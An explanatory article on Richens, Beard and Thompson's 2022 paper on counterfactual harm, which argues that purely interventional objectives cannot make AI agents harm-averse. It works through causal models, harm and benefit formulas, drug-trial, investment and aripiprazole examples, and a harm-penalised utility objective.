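# The argument that purely interventional objectives cannot make AI agents harm-averse

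## Interventions, counterfactuals and what it means to harm someone

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argued in *Counterfactual harm* that an AI agent cannot reliably avoid harming people if its objective depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes its actions would cause. For any such objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that an optimal policy for the agent becomes needlessly harmful, meaning that another available action would do the person less harm and serve her at least as well on average. Retraining the agent after the change does not remove the problem.

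Jonathan Richens (DeepMind), Rory Beard (Comind) and Daniel Thompson (Babylon) published the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. They considered the problem pressing because, by their account, all standard machine learning algorithms pursue interventional objectives.

The argument starts from the idea that harm involves a comparison. To tell whether a doctor harmed a patient, we have to know how that same patient would have fared if the doctor had decided differently. Outcome probabilities are not enough to determine this, because two treatments can have the same survival rate even though only one of them ever kills a patient who would have lived without it. Making this idea precise requires some terms from the study of causation, a little decision theory and a definition of harm.

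### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model gives each variable in a system as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In the version that Richens and colleagues use, it has five parts:

- the observable variables;
- one noise variable for each of them;
- a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop;
- a function for each observable variable, which takes the values of its direct causes and its noise term and returns its value;
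- a probability distribution over the noise.

All the randomness in such a model comes from the noise terms. Given their values, the functions determine everything else. The definition also requires the noise terms to be independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes of the observable variables.

Suppose Maria has an infection and may take a drug. Let A = 1 if she takes it and 0 if she does not, and let Y = 1 if she recovers and 0 if she does not. In the model, Y = f(A, E), where the noise term E stands for everything else that affects her recovery, such as the strain of the infection and the state of her immune system. Because there are only two actions and two outcomes, E can matter in only four ways. A patient may recover with or without the drug, only with it, only without it, or in neither case.

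An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) represents this by replacing the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation alone. Setting a variable A to 1 is usually written do(A = 1). Outside a trial, the factors that lead people to take a drug can distort a comparison between those who take it and those who don't. If richer patients take it more often and are healthier to begin with, the drug will look better than it is. A randomised trial aims to stop such factors from influencing who takes the drug. In the encyclopedia's example, a coin flip decides who gets a drug for hypertension, so education and health insurance no longer affect the choice.

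Maria's potential outcome Y₁ is the outcome she would have under do(A = 1), and Y₀ is the outcome she would have under do(A = 0). The interventional distribution of an action gives the probability of each outcome if someone takes that action, such as the probability that Y₁ = 1. A perfect randomised trial would measure these probabilities.

### What a trial cannot measure

Suppose that a very large trial finds that 70% of patients recover with the drug and 40% recover without it. Many different populations would produce these two figures. Here are two of them, with invented numbers:

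| How the patient responds | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 40% | 20% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 30% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 20% |
| Recovers in neither case | 30% | 10% |

The recovery rate with the drug is the sum of the first two rows, 70% in both columns. The rate without it is the sum of the first and third rows, 40% in both. But the drug prevents recovery in one in five patients in Population 2 and in none in Population 1.

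The shares in the table are the joint distribution of potential outcomes, meaning the probabilities of how the same person would fare under each action. A trial cannot observe this distribution because each participant either takes the drug or goes without it, and so shows only one of her two potential outcomes. A larger trial would only make the 70% and 40% estimates more precise. The doctors also cannot try the other option on Maria after she recovers, because she no longer has the infection. If h is the share of patients who recover only without the drug, then 0.4 − h recover either way, 0.3 + h recover only with the drug, and 0.3 − h never recover. Every value of h from 0 to 0.3 is consistent with the trial.

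Now suppose that Maria took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? This is a counterfactual question because it asks what would have happened instead in a particular case that has already occurred. To answer it with a structural causal model, one first uses the facts to narrow down the noise. Maria recovered on the drug, so she must belong to the first or second row. One then changes the action to A = 0, keeps the noise as it was, and works out Y again. In Population 1, 30 of every 70 patients like her needed the drug, so the probability that she would not have recovered without it is about 43%. In Population 2, it is 50 in 70, or about 71%. This quantity is called the probability of necessity, and Richens and colleagues use it to introduce counterfactual probabilities in general. They point out that data alone cannot identify it, because it involves the outcomes of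 two incompatible actions, which nobody can measure jointly. But anyone who knows the function f and the distribution of the noise can calculate it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers how often people who happen to take the drug recover, doing covers how often people would recover if a doctor gave it to them, and imagining covers what would have happened to Maria without it. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) notes that even claims about the effects of interventions require assumptions that a purely associational analysis does not. Randomisation goes a long way towards meeting that requirement, but the question about Maria also requires knowing how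 the same patient responds to both actions, which randomisation does not reveal.

Richens and colleagues argue that some behaviour people might want from a machine requires more than reasoning about associations and interventions, the lower two rungs of Pearl's causal ladder.

### Utility, objectives and the treatment effect

Decision theory represents what a person wants by a utility function, which gives a higher number to a state of affairs the more she prefers it. In the setting of Richens and colleagues the person is the user, and her utility U(a, x, y) may depend on the action a, the outcome y and the context x. The context covers whatever the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

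E[U | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) × U(a, x, y), summed over all outcomes y.

If Maria cares only about recovering, her utility is 1 if she recovers and 0 if she doesn't. Taking the drug then has an expected utility of 0.7, and going without it has 0.4. If the drug also has a side effect that lowers her utility by 0.1 whether or not she recovers, its expected utility drops to 0.6, which is still higher than 0.4, so she should still take it.

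A learning agent's objective is the quantity it is trained to maximize. The designers choose a function J(a, x, y) that scores combinations of action, context and outcome, and the agent's best action in a given context is the one with the highest expected J. J may be the user's utility, but the agent may also know nothing about what the user wants. J might instead be a loss that the designers want to minimize, the total reward an agent collects over time, or a score that a second model has learned from human feedback.

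In all these examples, once J is fixed, the probabilities of outcomes under each action are enough to find the best action. Richens and colleagues call such an objective factual, and define it as the expected value of some function J. The term "interventional objective" is a little wider, since it covers any rule that scores actions by their interventional distributions alone. For example, a rule might score a drug by its average effect minus a penalty for the variance of that effect. The variance depends on the square of the average, so this score is not in general the expected value of any fixed J, but one can still compute it from outcome probabilities. Richens and colleagues nonetheless treat such a rule as factual when they discuss risk aversion. A counterfactual objective, by contrast, also depends on the joint distribution of potential outcomes, so it could tell Population 1 from Population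 2.

In medicine the usual objective is the treatment effect. For patients with context x, the conditional average treatment effect is the average outcome with the treatment minus the average outcome without it:

CATE(x) = E[Y₁ | x] − E[Y₀ | x].

The treatment effect of Maria's drug is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the patient's utility depends on recovery alone, and nothing hidden influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, choosing the treatment with the largest effect is the same as maximising her expected utility, because the subtracted term is the same for every treatment under comparison. The treatment effect also equals the share of patients who recover only with the drug minus the share who recover only without it. In the table, this is 30 − 0 percentage points in Population 1 and 50 − 20 in Population 2. The result is the same, so a doctor who goes by the treatment effect has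 no reason to care which population she is treating.

### The counterfactual comparative account of harm

Richens and colleagues cite the medical maxim "first, do no harm", which puts a doctor's duty not to harm her patients before her duty to benefit them. They also note that a negligence claim in tort law must establish that significant harm occurred. Both the maxim and the law are hard to apply without a definition of harm. Richens and colleagues use the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition in philosophy. On this account, an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred, and benefits her overall if and only if she would have been worse off.

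Erik Carlson's *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (2018) uses the same wording as a standard statement of the account and explains that the word "overall" matters. Someone who breaks your leg while saving your life does you some harm, but has probably benefited you on the whole. The account also makes sense of the common belief that death can be bad for the person who dies, because a person who would otherwise have had many good years is worse off for losing them, even if she feels nothing. Carlson counts this and the account's simplicity among its virtues, though he goes on to argue against the account.

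On this account, the patients harmed in the drug trial are those in the third row. Suppose Tom takes the drug and does not recover. The drug harmed him if he would have recovered without it, but not if he would have stayed ill anyway. His trial record is the same in either case, showing that he took the drug and did not recover. In both populations, 30 of every 100 patients who take the drug have this record. The drug harmed none of those 30 in Population 1 and 20 of them in Population 2.

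Philosophers usually spell out "would have been" in terms of possible worlds. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) counts an event as harmful overall if the person is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur than she is as a result of it. A structural causal model lets us calculate a substitute for that world by keeping the noise as it was, changing the action and working out the consequences. An agent that has not yet acted can use the same method to work out whether an action would do harm. In Carlson's example, whether escaping from a labour camp would benefit you depends on how you would fare if you stayed in the camp, not on your actual life, in which you were never there. Likewise, the harm a drug would do to Tom depends on how he would fare with it and without it, all else about him being equal.

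The counterfactual comparative account suits Richens and colleagues largely because it fits causal models. It compares a factual outcome with a counterfactual one, which a causal model can supply, and a utility function can measure how much better one is than the other. Its wide acceptance also counts in its favour, though philosophers still dispute it. Klocksiem tried to answer five objections in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), and Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the LSE, raised one in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). Richens and colleagues believe that the best-known problem cases also trouble theories of what caused a particular event, and that a careful causal analysis resolves them.

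Richens and colleagues make one change to the philosophers' definition, which compares performing an action with not performing it. That comparison is often vague, because the agent may have had many alternatives, so they measure harm against a specified default action. For a new medicine, the natural default may be a placebo. For a careless medical decision, it may be what standard clinical practice would have prescribed. In Maria's and Tom's case, the default is going without the drug.

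## Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues introduce their argument with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%.

Half of the patients whom treatment 1 fails to cure survive anyway, so its survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 also has a survival rate of 0.8. Both have a treatment effect of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and a patient who cares only about surviving gets the same expected utility from either.

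Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after receiving it would have lived without it, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered on their own. They cite no study of which treatment doctors choose. The mathematics doesn't depend on this claim about doctors, since it only requires that the treatments differ in how much harm they do.

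### Who lives under each option

To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues write down a structural causal model in which three hidden factors, which could for example be genetic, determine how a patient responds:

- Half of the patients are robust, meaning that they survive the disease without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, so that it has no effect on them.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them.

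The factors are independent of one another. Let Y₀, Y₁ and Y₂ be a patient's outcomes with no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2, where 1 means that she lives and 0 that she dies. Then Y₀ = 1 if she is robust, Y₁ = 1 if she is robust or not resistant, and Y₂ = 1 if she is not allergic. There are eight kinds of patient:

| Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Share of patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
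|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4% | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16% | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6% | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | no | no | 24% | lives | lives | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4% | dies | dies | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16% | dies | dies | lives |
| no | no | yes | 6% | dies | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24% | dies | lives | lives |

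Adding up the shares of those who live gives 50% with no treatment and 80% with either treatment, as the example requires.

Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic (the first and third rows), who make up 10% of the total. It also kills the other allergic patients, another 10%, but the disease would have killed them anyway, so on the counterfactual comparative account the treatment did not harm them overall. No row contains a patient who lives without treatment and dies after treatment 1.

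### The formulas for harm and benefit

Counting deaths is enough here because the patient's utility is either 1 or 0. The general definition also has to cover cases where people are better or worse off by different amounts. Suppose that an agent took action a in context x, and that outcome y followed. Let Y′ be the outcome that the same person would have had under the default action ā. Richens and colleagues define the harm of the action as

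h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y′ = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)},

and its benefit as

b(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y′ = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(a, x, y) − U(ā, x, y′)},

where both sums run over all the outcomes y′ that the default action might have produced.

The probability in these formulas is conditional on what actually happened to the person. For each outcome she might have had instead, the harm formula measures how much better off she would have been. If she would have been worse off, the maximum replaces the negative number with zero, and that case counts towards the benefit instead. So a large benefit in one case cannot cancel a harm in another.

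In the example, the default action is no treatment. Suppose a patient dies after treatment 2. She must have been allergic, but being allergic is independent of being robust, so there was a 50% chance she would have lived without treatment. The harm is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If she dies after treatment 1, she cannot have been robust, so the harm is 0.

Before choosing an action, a doctor needs its expected harm, which averages h over the possible outcomes. For treatment 2, this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, since a patient has a 20% chance of dying, the harm in that case is 0.5, and survivors suffer no harm. The expected benefit is calculated the same way. Of every 80 patients who survive after treatment 1, 30 would have died without it, so the benefit to a survivor is 0.375 and the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3.

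| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, if the patient dies | 0 | 0.5 |
| Benefit, if the patient lives | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An action can also do harm without killing anyone. Suppose treatment 1 still had an 80% survival rate but left every survivor with a permanent tremor that lowered their utility from 1 to 0.9. The robust patients would have survived without the tremor if untreated, so each loses 0.1, and the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The 30% of patients the treatment saves gain 0.9 each, so the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

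### Why benefit minus harm equals the gain in utility

The treatments have the same expected utility even though one of them does more harm, because treatment 2 also does more good. It saves 40% of patients where treatment 1 saves 30%, and the extra benefit of 0.1 exactly offsets the extra harm. Richens and colleagues' first theorem says that this kind of accounting always works:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x].

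In other words, the expected utility that an action adds over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

The proof starts from a fact about any two numbers u and v, which is that

max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} = u − v.

If u is larger, the first term is u − v and the second is 0. If v is larger, the first term is 0, and subtracting the second, v − u, gives u − v again. If they are equal, both terms are 0, and so is u − v.

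Let u be the utility a person gets from action a, and v the utility she would have got from the default action ā. Averaging the left-hand side over the joint distribution of potential outcomes gives the expected benefit minus the expected harm. The right-hand side is u − v, so its average is the average of u minus the average of v. The average of u depends only on the probabilities of outcomes under a. The average of v depends only on the probabilities of outcomes under ā, because the model rules out hidden common causes of the action and the outcome.

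The benefit minus the harm is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2. Both equal the treatment effect, consistent with the theorem. In the version with the tremor, the expected utility of treatment 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This is 0.22 more than with no treatment, which again equals the benefit minus the harm, 0.27 − 0.05.

A trial can measure the left-hand side of the equation, because that side involves each action separately. From the trial, the doctor can learn how much larger the benefit is than the harm, but not how large either one is, because adding the same amount to both leaves the difference unchanged.

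### How much harm the survival rates allow

Suppose researchers know the three survival rates but nothing about robustness, resistance or allergies. The same arithmetic as for Maria's drug applies to either treatment. If h is the share of patients who would live only without it, then 0.5 − h would live either way, 0.3 + h would live only with it, and 0.2 − h would die either way. No share can be negative, so h must lie between 0 and 0.2. Among the patients who receive the treatment, it causes every death if h is 0.2 and none if h is 0.

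Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived general limits of this kind by linear programming. In the notation of the example, their result is

max{0, P(Y₀ = 1) − P(Y₁ = 1)} ≤ P(Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0) ≤ min{P(Y₀ = 1), P(Y₁ = 0)}.

The lower limit is max{0, 0.5 − 0.8} = 0 and the upper limit is min{0.5, 0.2} = 0.2. These limits are sharp, meaning no one can narrow them without further assumptions.

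Changing who is allergic to treatment 2 shows this. The harm is 0.2 if only robust patients are allergic, because every allergic patient would then have lived without the treatment, and 0 if only patients who aren't robust are allergic. Mixtures give every value in between, and the three survival rates stay the same throughout. The figure of 0.1 assumes that the allergy is independent of robustness, which is part of the model but not of the example's description of treatment 2.

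Saying that treatment 1 "does nothing" for 40% of patients means that each of them would have had the same outcome without it, which is a claim about the same person under two actions. A trial would show only that 80% of the treated patients survived, not that the treatment cured 60% and had no effect on the rest.

Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, note that some statisticians have calculated a single figure for harm by assuming that a patient's two potential outcomes are independent, given her measured characteristics. They object that no data can test this assumption. Richens and colleagues describe independence as the standard assumption in clinical trials, and their model makes it for treatment 2, which gives a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If we made the same assumption about treatment 1, the same calculation would give a harm of 0.1 for it too.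 The difference in harm between the treatments therefore comes entirely from what the example stipulates about individual patients, not from the trial results.

*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that the limits of the range are attainable only under extreme data-generating processes. In this example, though, the lower extreme is fairly ordinary. Any drug that helps some patients and has no effect on the others has a harm of exactly 0, and Richens and colleagues describe treatment 1 this way. The upper limit is harder to believe, since it requires that nobody who dies after the treatment would have died of the disease.

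The same problem arises outside medicine. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a company that tests a new version of its website and finds that half of the users click with each version. The new version may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have won over all the users who would not have clicked with the old one and lost all those who would have. The average effect is zero in both cases, and Kallus argues that this alone does not show that a change is harmless.

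### A model in which the treatments trade places

Because the two treatments have the same survival rate, it is easy to build a second model that fits all the data and reverses the verdict. This model keeps the three hidden factors and their probabilities, but the resistance now applies to treatment 2 and the allergy to treatment 1. A patient who takes treatment 1 now lives unless she is allergic to it, and a patient who takes treatment 2 lives if she is robust or is not resistant to it.

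| How the patient responds | Treatment 1, first model | Treatment 2, first model | Treatment 1, second model | Treatment 2, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with or without it | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Lives only with it | 30% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Lives only without it | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Dies either way | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

In the second model, treatment 1 harms 10% of patients and treatment 2 harms nobody. But if researchers randomly assigned patients to no treatment, treatment 1 or treatment 2, the expected survival rates would be 50%, 80% and 80% under either model.

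An agent with an interventional objective must therefore give each treatment the same score in both models. If it prefers treatment 1 in the first model, for instance because its designers penalized deaths after treatment 2, it will also prefer treatment 1 in the second model, where that is the harmful choice. Richens and colleagues use pairs of models like this in their general proof. Whether a patient has any reason to care which model is true is a separate question.

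Researchers could tell the models apart if they had a test for the allergy. In the first model, they would find that treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, while half of the allergic patients survive untreated. Since nobody else dies after treatment 2, they could conclude that it harms 10% of all patients. Kallus proves more generally that trial data determine the share of people harmed by a change of treatment policy only if, in almost every group with the same measured characteristics, either the two policies choose the same treatment or the outcome under one of the two treatments is certain. Grouping patients by the allergy test would meet that condition, because allergic patients always die after treatment 2 and the others always survive. But Richens and colleagues describe the allergic reaction as unforeseeable, so researchers in their example cannot group patients this way.

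The ambiguity also arises with outcomes other than life or death. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes a fictitious trial of a medicine at doses from 0 to 10, in which the average health score at dose t is 10 × sin(πt/14). Individual scores are normally distributed around that average with a variance of 1. The average is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6.

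De Lara gives two models that fit this trial. The first adds each patient's personal noise term to the average at every dose. The second adds it at doses below 5 and subtracts it at doses above 5. Because the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, the distribution of scores at each dose is the same in both models.

Suppose Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, which is 2.8 below the average. With dose 6, she would have scored about 6.9 according to the first model and 12.6 according to the second. In the first model, every patient would score 1.9 points higher on dose 6 than on dose 4, so the higher dose harms nobody relative to dose 4. In the second, the higher dose harms about 17% of patients, because those who score well above average at dose 4 would do worse on dose 6.

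## The objective that subtracts harm from utility

Expected utility ranks the two treatments equally because the extra patients whom treatment 2 saves exactly make up for the patients it kills. Richens and colleagues want an agent that gives more weight to the patients it kills. They leave the patient's utility function as it is and subtract a multiple of the harm, which gives the harm-penalised utility:

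V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ × h(a, x, y).

The number λ (lambda) is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with λ = 0 maximises expected utility and is indifferent to harm. If λ is positive, the agent will give up some expected utility for a large enough reduction in expected harm. An agent with a negative λ would give up utility to do more harm.

### Lambda as an exchange rate

Before acting, the agent does not know the outcome, so it maximises the average of V, which is E[U | a, x] − λ × E[h | a, x]. Splitting the gain in expected utility over the default action into benefit minus harm, as before, gives

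E[V | a, x] = E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) × E[h | a, x].

The first term is the same for every action, so only the benefit and the harm affect the choice. The agent accepts one more unit of harm only if it comes with at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. With λ = 1, for example, the agent will accept a treatment that kills one more patient who would have lived untreated only if that treatment also saves at least two more who would have died.

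Lambda does not depend on the units of utility. If we measured a patient's utility from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, harm and benefit would both grow a hundredfold and the agent would make the same choices.

For the two treatments, the numbers are:

| | Expected utility | Expected harm | Expected harm-penalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
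| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

Any positive λ, however small, makes the agent prefer treatment 1, because the treatments tie on expected utility and the penalty breaks the tie.

If treatment 1 is unavailable, the agent must choose between treatment 2 and no treatment. It gives treatment 2 if 0.8 − 0.1λ > 0.5, or λ < 3. At λ = 3 it is indifferent, because the benefit of 0.4 is 1 + λ = 4 times the harm of 0.1. Above 3 it leaves patients untreated, although 80% of them would survive with treatment 2 and only 50% without it.

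When treatment 1 leaves survivors with a tremor, the agent has to trade utility against harm even when all three options are available. Treatment 1 then has an expected utility of 0.72 and an expected harm of 0.05, so its score is 0.72 − 0.05λ. The agent chooses treatment 2 if λ is below 1.6, treatment 1 if λ is between 1.6 and 4.4, and no treatment if λ is above 4.4. The mathematics does not determine which of these agents a hospital should want, so somebody has to choose λ.

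The harm term makes this a counterfactual objective. In the second model of the treatments, where the allergy is to treatment 1, an agent with the same λ would prefer treatment 2, even though the survival rates are the same. The agent therefore needs the causal model to calculate its score, or at least an upper bound on the harm to use instead. Harm penalties belong to a wider class of utilities that depend on what would have happened under other decisions, which Koch and Imai (2026) study in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*.

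### Why the agent never takes a strictly harmful action

The main results of Richens and colleagues do not require an agent to have any particular λ. They only ask whether it avoids strictly harmful actions. An action a is strictly harmful if some other available action a′ has

E[U | a′, x] ≥ E[U | a, x] and E[h | a′, x] < E[h | a, x].

Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available, because treatment 1 has the same expected utility and does no harm. An objective is strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximises it has some chance of taking a strictly harmful action. The paper's second theorem is that expected harm-penalised utility is never a strictly harmful objective, for any utility function, environment, default action and positive λ.

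To prove it, suppose that an action a maximises the expected harm-penalised utility and is also strictly harmful. Then there is an action a′ with at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Since λ is positive, a′ also has a smaller penalty, so

E[U | a′, x] − λ × E[h | a′, x] > E[U | a, x] − λ × E[h | a, x].

But then *a* did not maximise the objective after all. The same holds for policies that choose at random, because such a policy is optimal only if every action it might take is optimal.

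The published proof has plus signs where these minus signs should be. With plus signs, the inequality is false for the two treatments, since it would require 0.8 + 0.1λ to be less than 0.8. The slip does not affect the theorem.

The proof assumes only one thing about harm, which is that the same h appears in the objective and in the definition of a strictly harmful action. It would work equally well if h stood for the price of the treatment. The theorem therefore shows only that an agent that penalises a quantity will not accept more of it without a gain in utility. It is not evidence that the counterfactual comparative account of harm is right.

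The theorem holds in every environment, so it also holds after any outcome shift, provided that the agent calculates harm from the new causal model. If the second model of the treatments is true but the agent still believes the first, it will choose treatment 1, which is now the strictly harmful option.

Avoiding strictly harmful actions is also a weak requirement. An action with a higher expected utility than all the others cannot be strictly harmful, no matter how much harm it does, because no alternative serves the person at least as well on average. Treatment 2 is therefore not strictly harmful when the only alternative is no treatment, and this would be true even if every patient it killed would have lived without it. The value of λ matters for decisions like this one, but the theorem requires only that λ be positive.

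### Three ways to manage an investment

Richens and colleagues use an example from finance to show how harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Alice invests $80 in the stock market. Her return Y follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, so there is a 16% chance that it is negative. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three things it could do:

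- multiply the investment by a number K between 0 and 20, which changes the return to K × Y;
- make a clever trade that Alice did not know about, which adds $10 to her return whatever the market does;
- cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

The default action is to leave the investment alone, which is the same as choosing K = 1.

To calculate the harm, we need to know how much better or worse off each action would leave Alice than the default. If this gain follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected harm is

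E[h] = s × [φ(m/s) − (m/s) × (1 − Φ(m/s))],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For K = 20, Alice gains 19 × Y, so m and s are both $1,900. The expected harm is therefore 1,900 × (0.242 − 0.159), or about $158. The expected benefit is always m plus the expected harm.

| Action | Average return | Standard deviation | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
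|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,058 | $158 |
| Add $10 | $110 | $100 | $10 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $31 | $51 |

(A sign error in the paper's appendix makes the harm of cancelling about $31 instead of $51. The agents' choices are the same with either figure.)

The first agent maximises the average return and therefore multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

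The second agent is averse to variance. It maximises the average return minus β times the variance, where β measures how much it dislikes variance. Its options score as follows:

- multiplying by K scores 100K − 10,000βK²;
- adding $10 scores 110 − 10,000β;
- cancelling scores 80.

The best multiple is K = 1/(200β), up to the limit of 20, and below that limit it scores 1/(4β). As β rises, the agent multiplies the investment by less. At β = 0.003125, K is 1.6 and the score is 80. For any higher β, the agent cancels the investment.

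The agent never makes the clever trade, which would make Alice $10 richer in every possible case. Adding $10 becomes better than multiplying only at a β of about 0.0032, and by then cancelling is already better than both. If β is above 0.003125, the agent cancels, which takes Alice out of a market where she had a 58% chance of making more than $80. Richens and colleagues explain this by saying that an interventional objective cannot distinguish the losses an agent causes from those that would have happened anyway.

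But the result depends on the option to cancel. Without that option, the variance-averse agent would make the trade for any β between about 0.0032 and 0.0078. The trade adds $10 to the average without changing the variance, so the agent always prefers it to leaving the investment alone, even though its objective is interventional.

The third agent maximises the average return minus λ times the expected harm. For K of at least 1, the harm is 8.33 × (K − 1) dollars, so the score changes at a constant rate as K increases and the best K is either 1 or 20. Multiplying by 20 scores 2,000 − 158λ, and adding $10 scores 110. The agent therefore adds $10 only if λ is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, like the agent that maximises only the average return.

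Harm aversion therefore differs from caution about losses. An agent with λ = 10 requires $11 of benefit for every dollar of harm, but it still exposes Alice to a 16% chance of a loss 20 times as large as the one she would have had, because the expected benefit of the gamble is 13 times the expected harm. If λ is large enough for the agent to make the trade instead, Alice still has a 14% chance of a negative return, and no increase in λ will lead the agent to protect her from it. Those losses come from her own investment, so they do not count as harm by the agent.

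Cancelling counts as harmful because it takes away gains that Alice would have had. Buying many kinds of insurance also counts as harmful. A person who pays for insurance and never needs it is worse off than if she had not bought it, and if having no insurance is the default, the agent gives that loss more weight than the protection.

In this example, it is fairly clear what would have happened otherwise. An $80 investment does not move the market, so the market return is the same whether the assistant multiplies the investment or leaves it alone. In medicine, we can't work out what would have happened otherwise this easily.

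### The best dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues also apply their objective to a model based on real trials. *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016) combined five randomised, double-blind trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole in schizoaffective patients. The trials included nearly 1,600 people and compared doses of up to 30 mg a day with a placebo. They measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which has 30 items scored from 1 to 7. On average, patients improved more on the drug than on the placebo, with the largest difference, 10.4 points, at 19.32 mg a day on the combined dose-response curve.

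The model for a patient's improvement y at dose a is

y = θ₁ × a + θ₂ × f(a) + ε,

where, for doses between 10 and 30 mg,

f(a) = [a³ − 1.5 × (a − 10)³] / 900.

Below 10 mg, the second term in the bracket is zero. The coefficient θ₁ has a mean of 0.937 and a variance of 0.03, and θ₂ has a mean of −1.156 and a variance of 0.10. The noise term ε stands for everything else that affects the patient's improvement. At 19.3 mg, f(a) is about 6.65, so the average improvement over no drug is 0.937 × 19.3 − 1.156 × 6.65, or about 10.4 points.

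The patient's utility in this model is her improvement, so side effects do not count. Harm is the improvement that a patient loses by taking the drug instead of a dose of zero. The improvement due to the drug, θ₁ × a + θ₂ × f(a), varies because the coefficients vary, and its standard deviation at 19.3 mg is about 3.9 points. Putting this and the average of 10.4 into the formula for harm gives the first row of the table, and the same calculation at lower doses gives the other rows.

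| Dose (mg a day) | Average improvement over no drug | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 | 10.40 points | 0.0052 points |
| 18.3 | 10.38 points | 0.0026 points |
| 17.3 | 10.31 points | 0.0012 points |
| 16.3 | 10.19 points | 0.0005 points |

An agent with λ = 0 chooses 19.3 mg, and with λ = 100 it chooses 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues emphasise that, near the top of the curve, harm can be reduced with little loss of effect. A slightly lower dose halves the harm and reduces the effect by only 0.2%, and a further reduction removes 90% of the harm and 2% of the effect. Both figures match the table. They conclude that maximising expected utility while ignoring harm will often lead to extreme amounts of harm.

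The word "extreme" does not fit the absolute numbers. At 19.3 mg, the expected harm is about 0.005 points on a scale from 30 to 210, and about 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse on the drug than without it. Removing 90% of this harm prevents less than 0.005 points of harm per patient but lowers the average improvement by about 0.2 points, more than 40 times as much.

This is why the example needs such a large λ. The paper justifies it by the high ratio of benefit to harm that medicine requires, but at 19.3 mg the benefit is already about 2,000 times the harm. The agent with λ = 100 rejects that dose because going from 17.3 to 19.3 mg adds only about 24 units of benefit for each unit of harm, and this agent requires 101. With λ = 10, the agent would lower the dose only to about 18.7 mg.

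### Where the harm figures come from

The trials directly support one part of this result, without any counterfactuals. The average improvement hardly changes between 16 and 19 mg, so a doctor can lower the dose a little without giving up much of the effect. Crippa and Orsini note that developers of new drugs often look for a dose that is almost as effective as the best one and has fewer side effects, and they estimate that 10.43 mg a day achieves 80% of the maximum effect.

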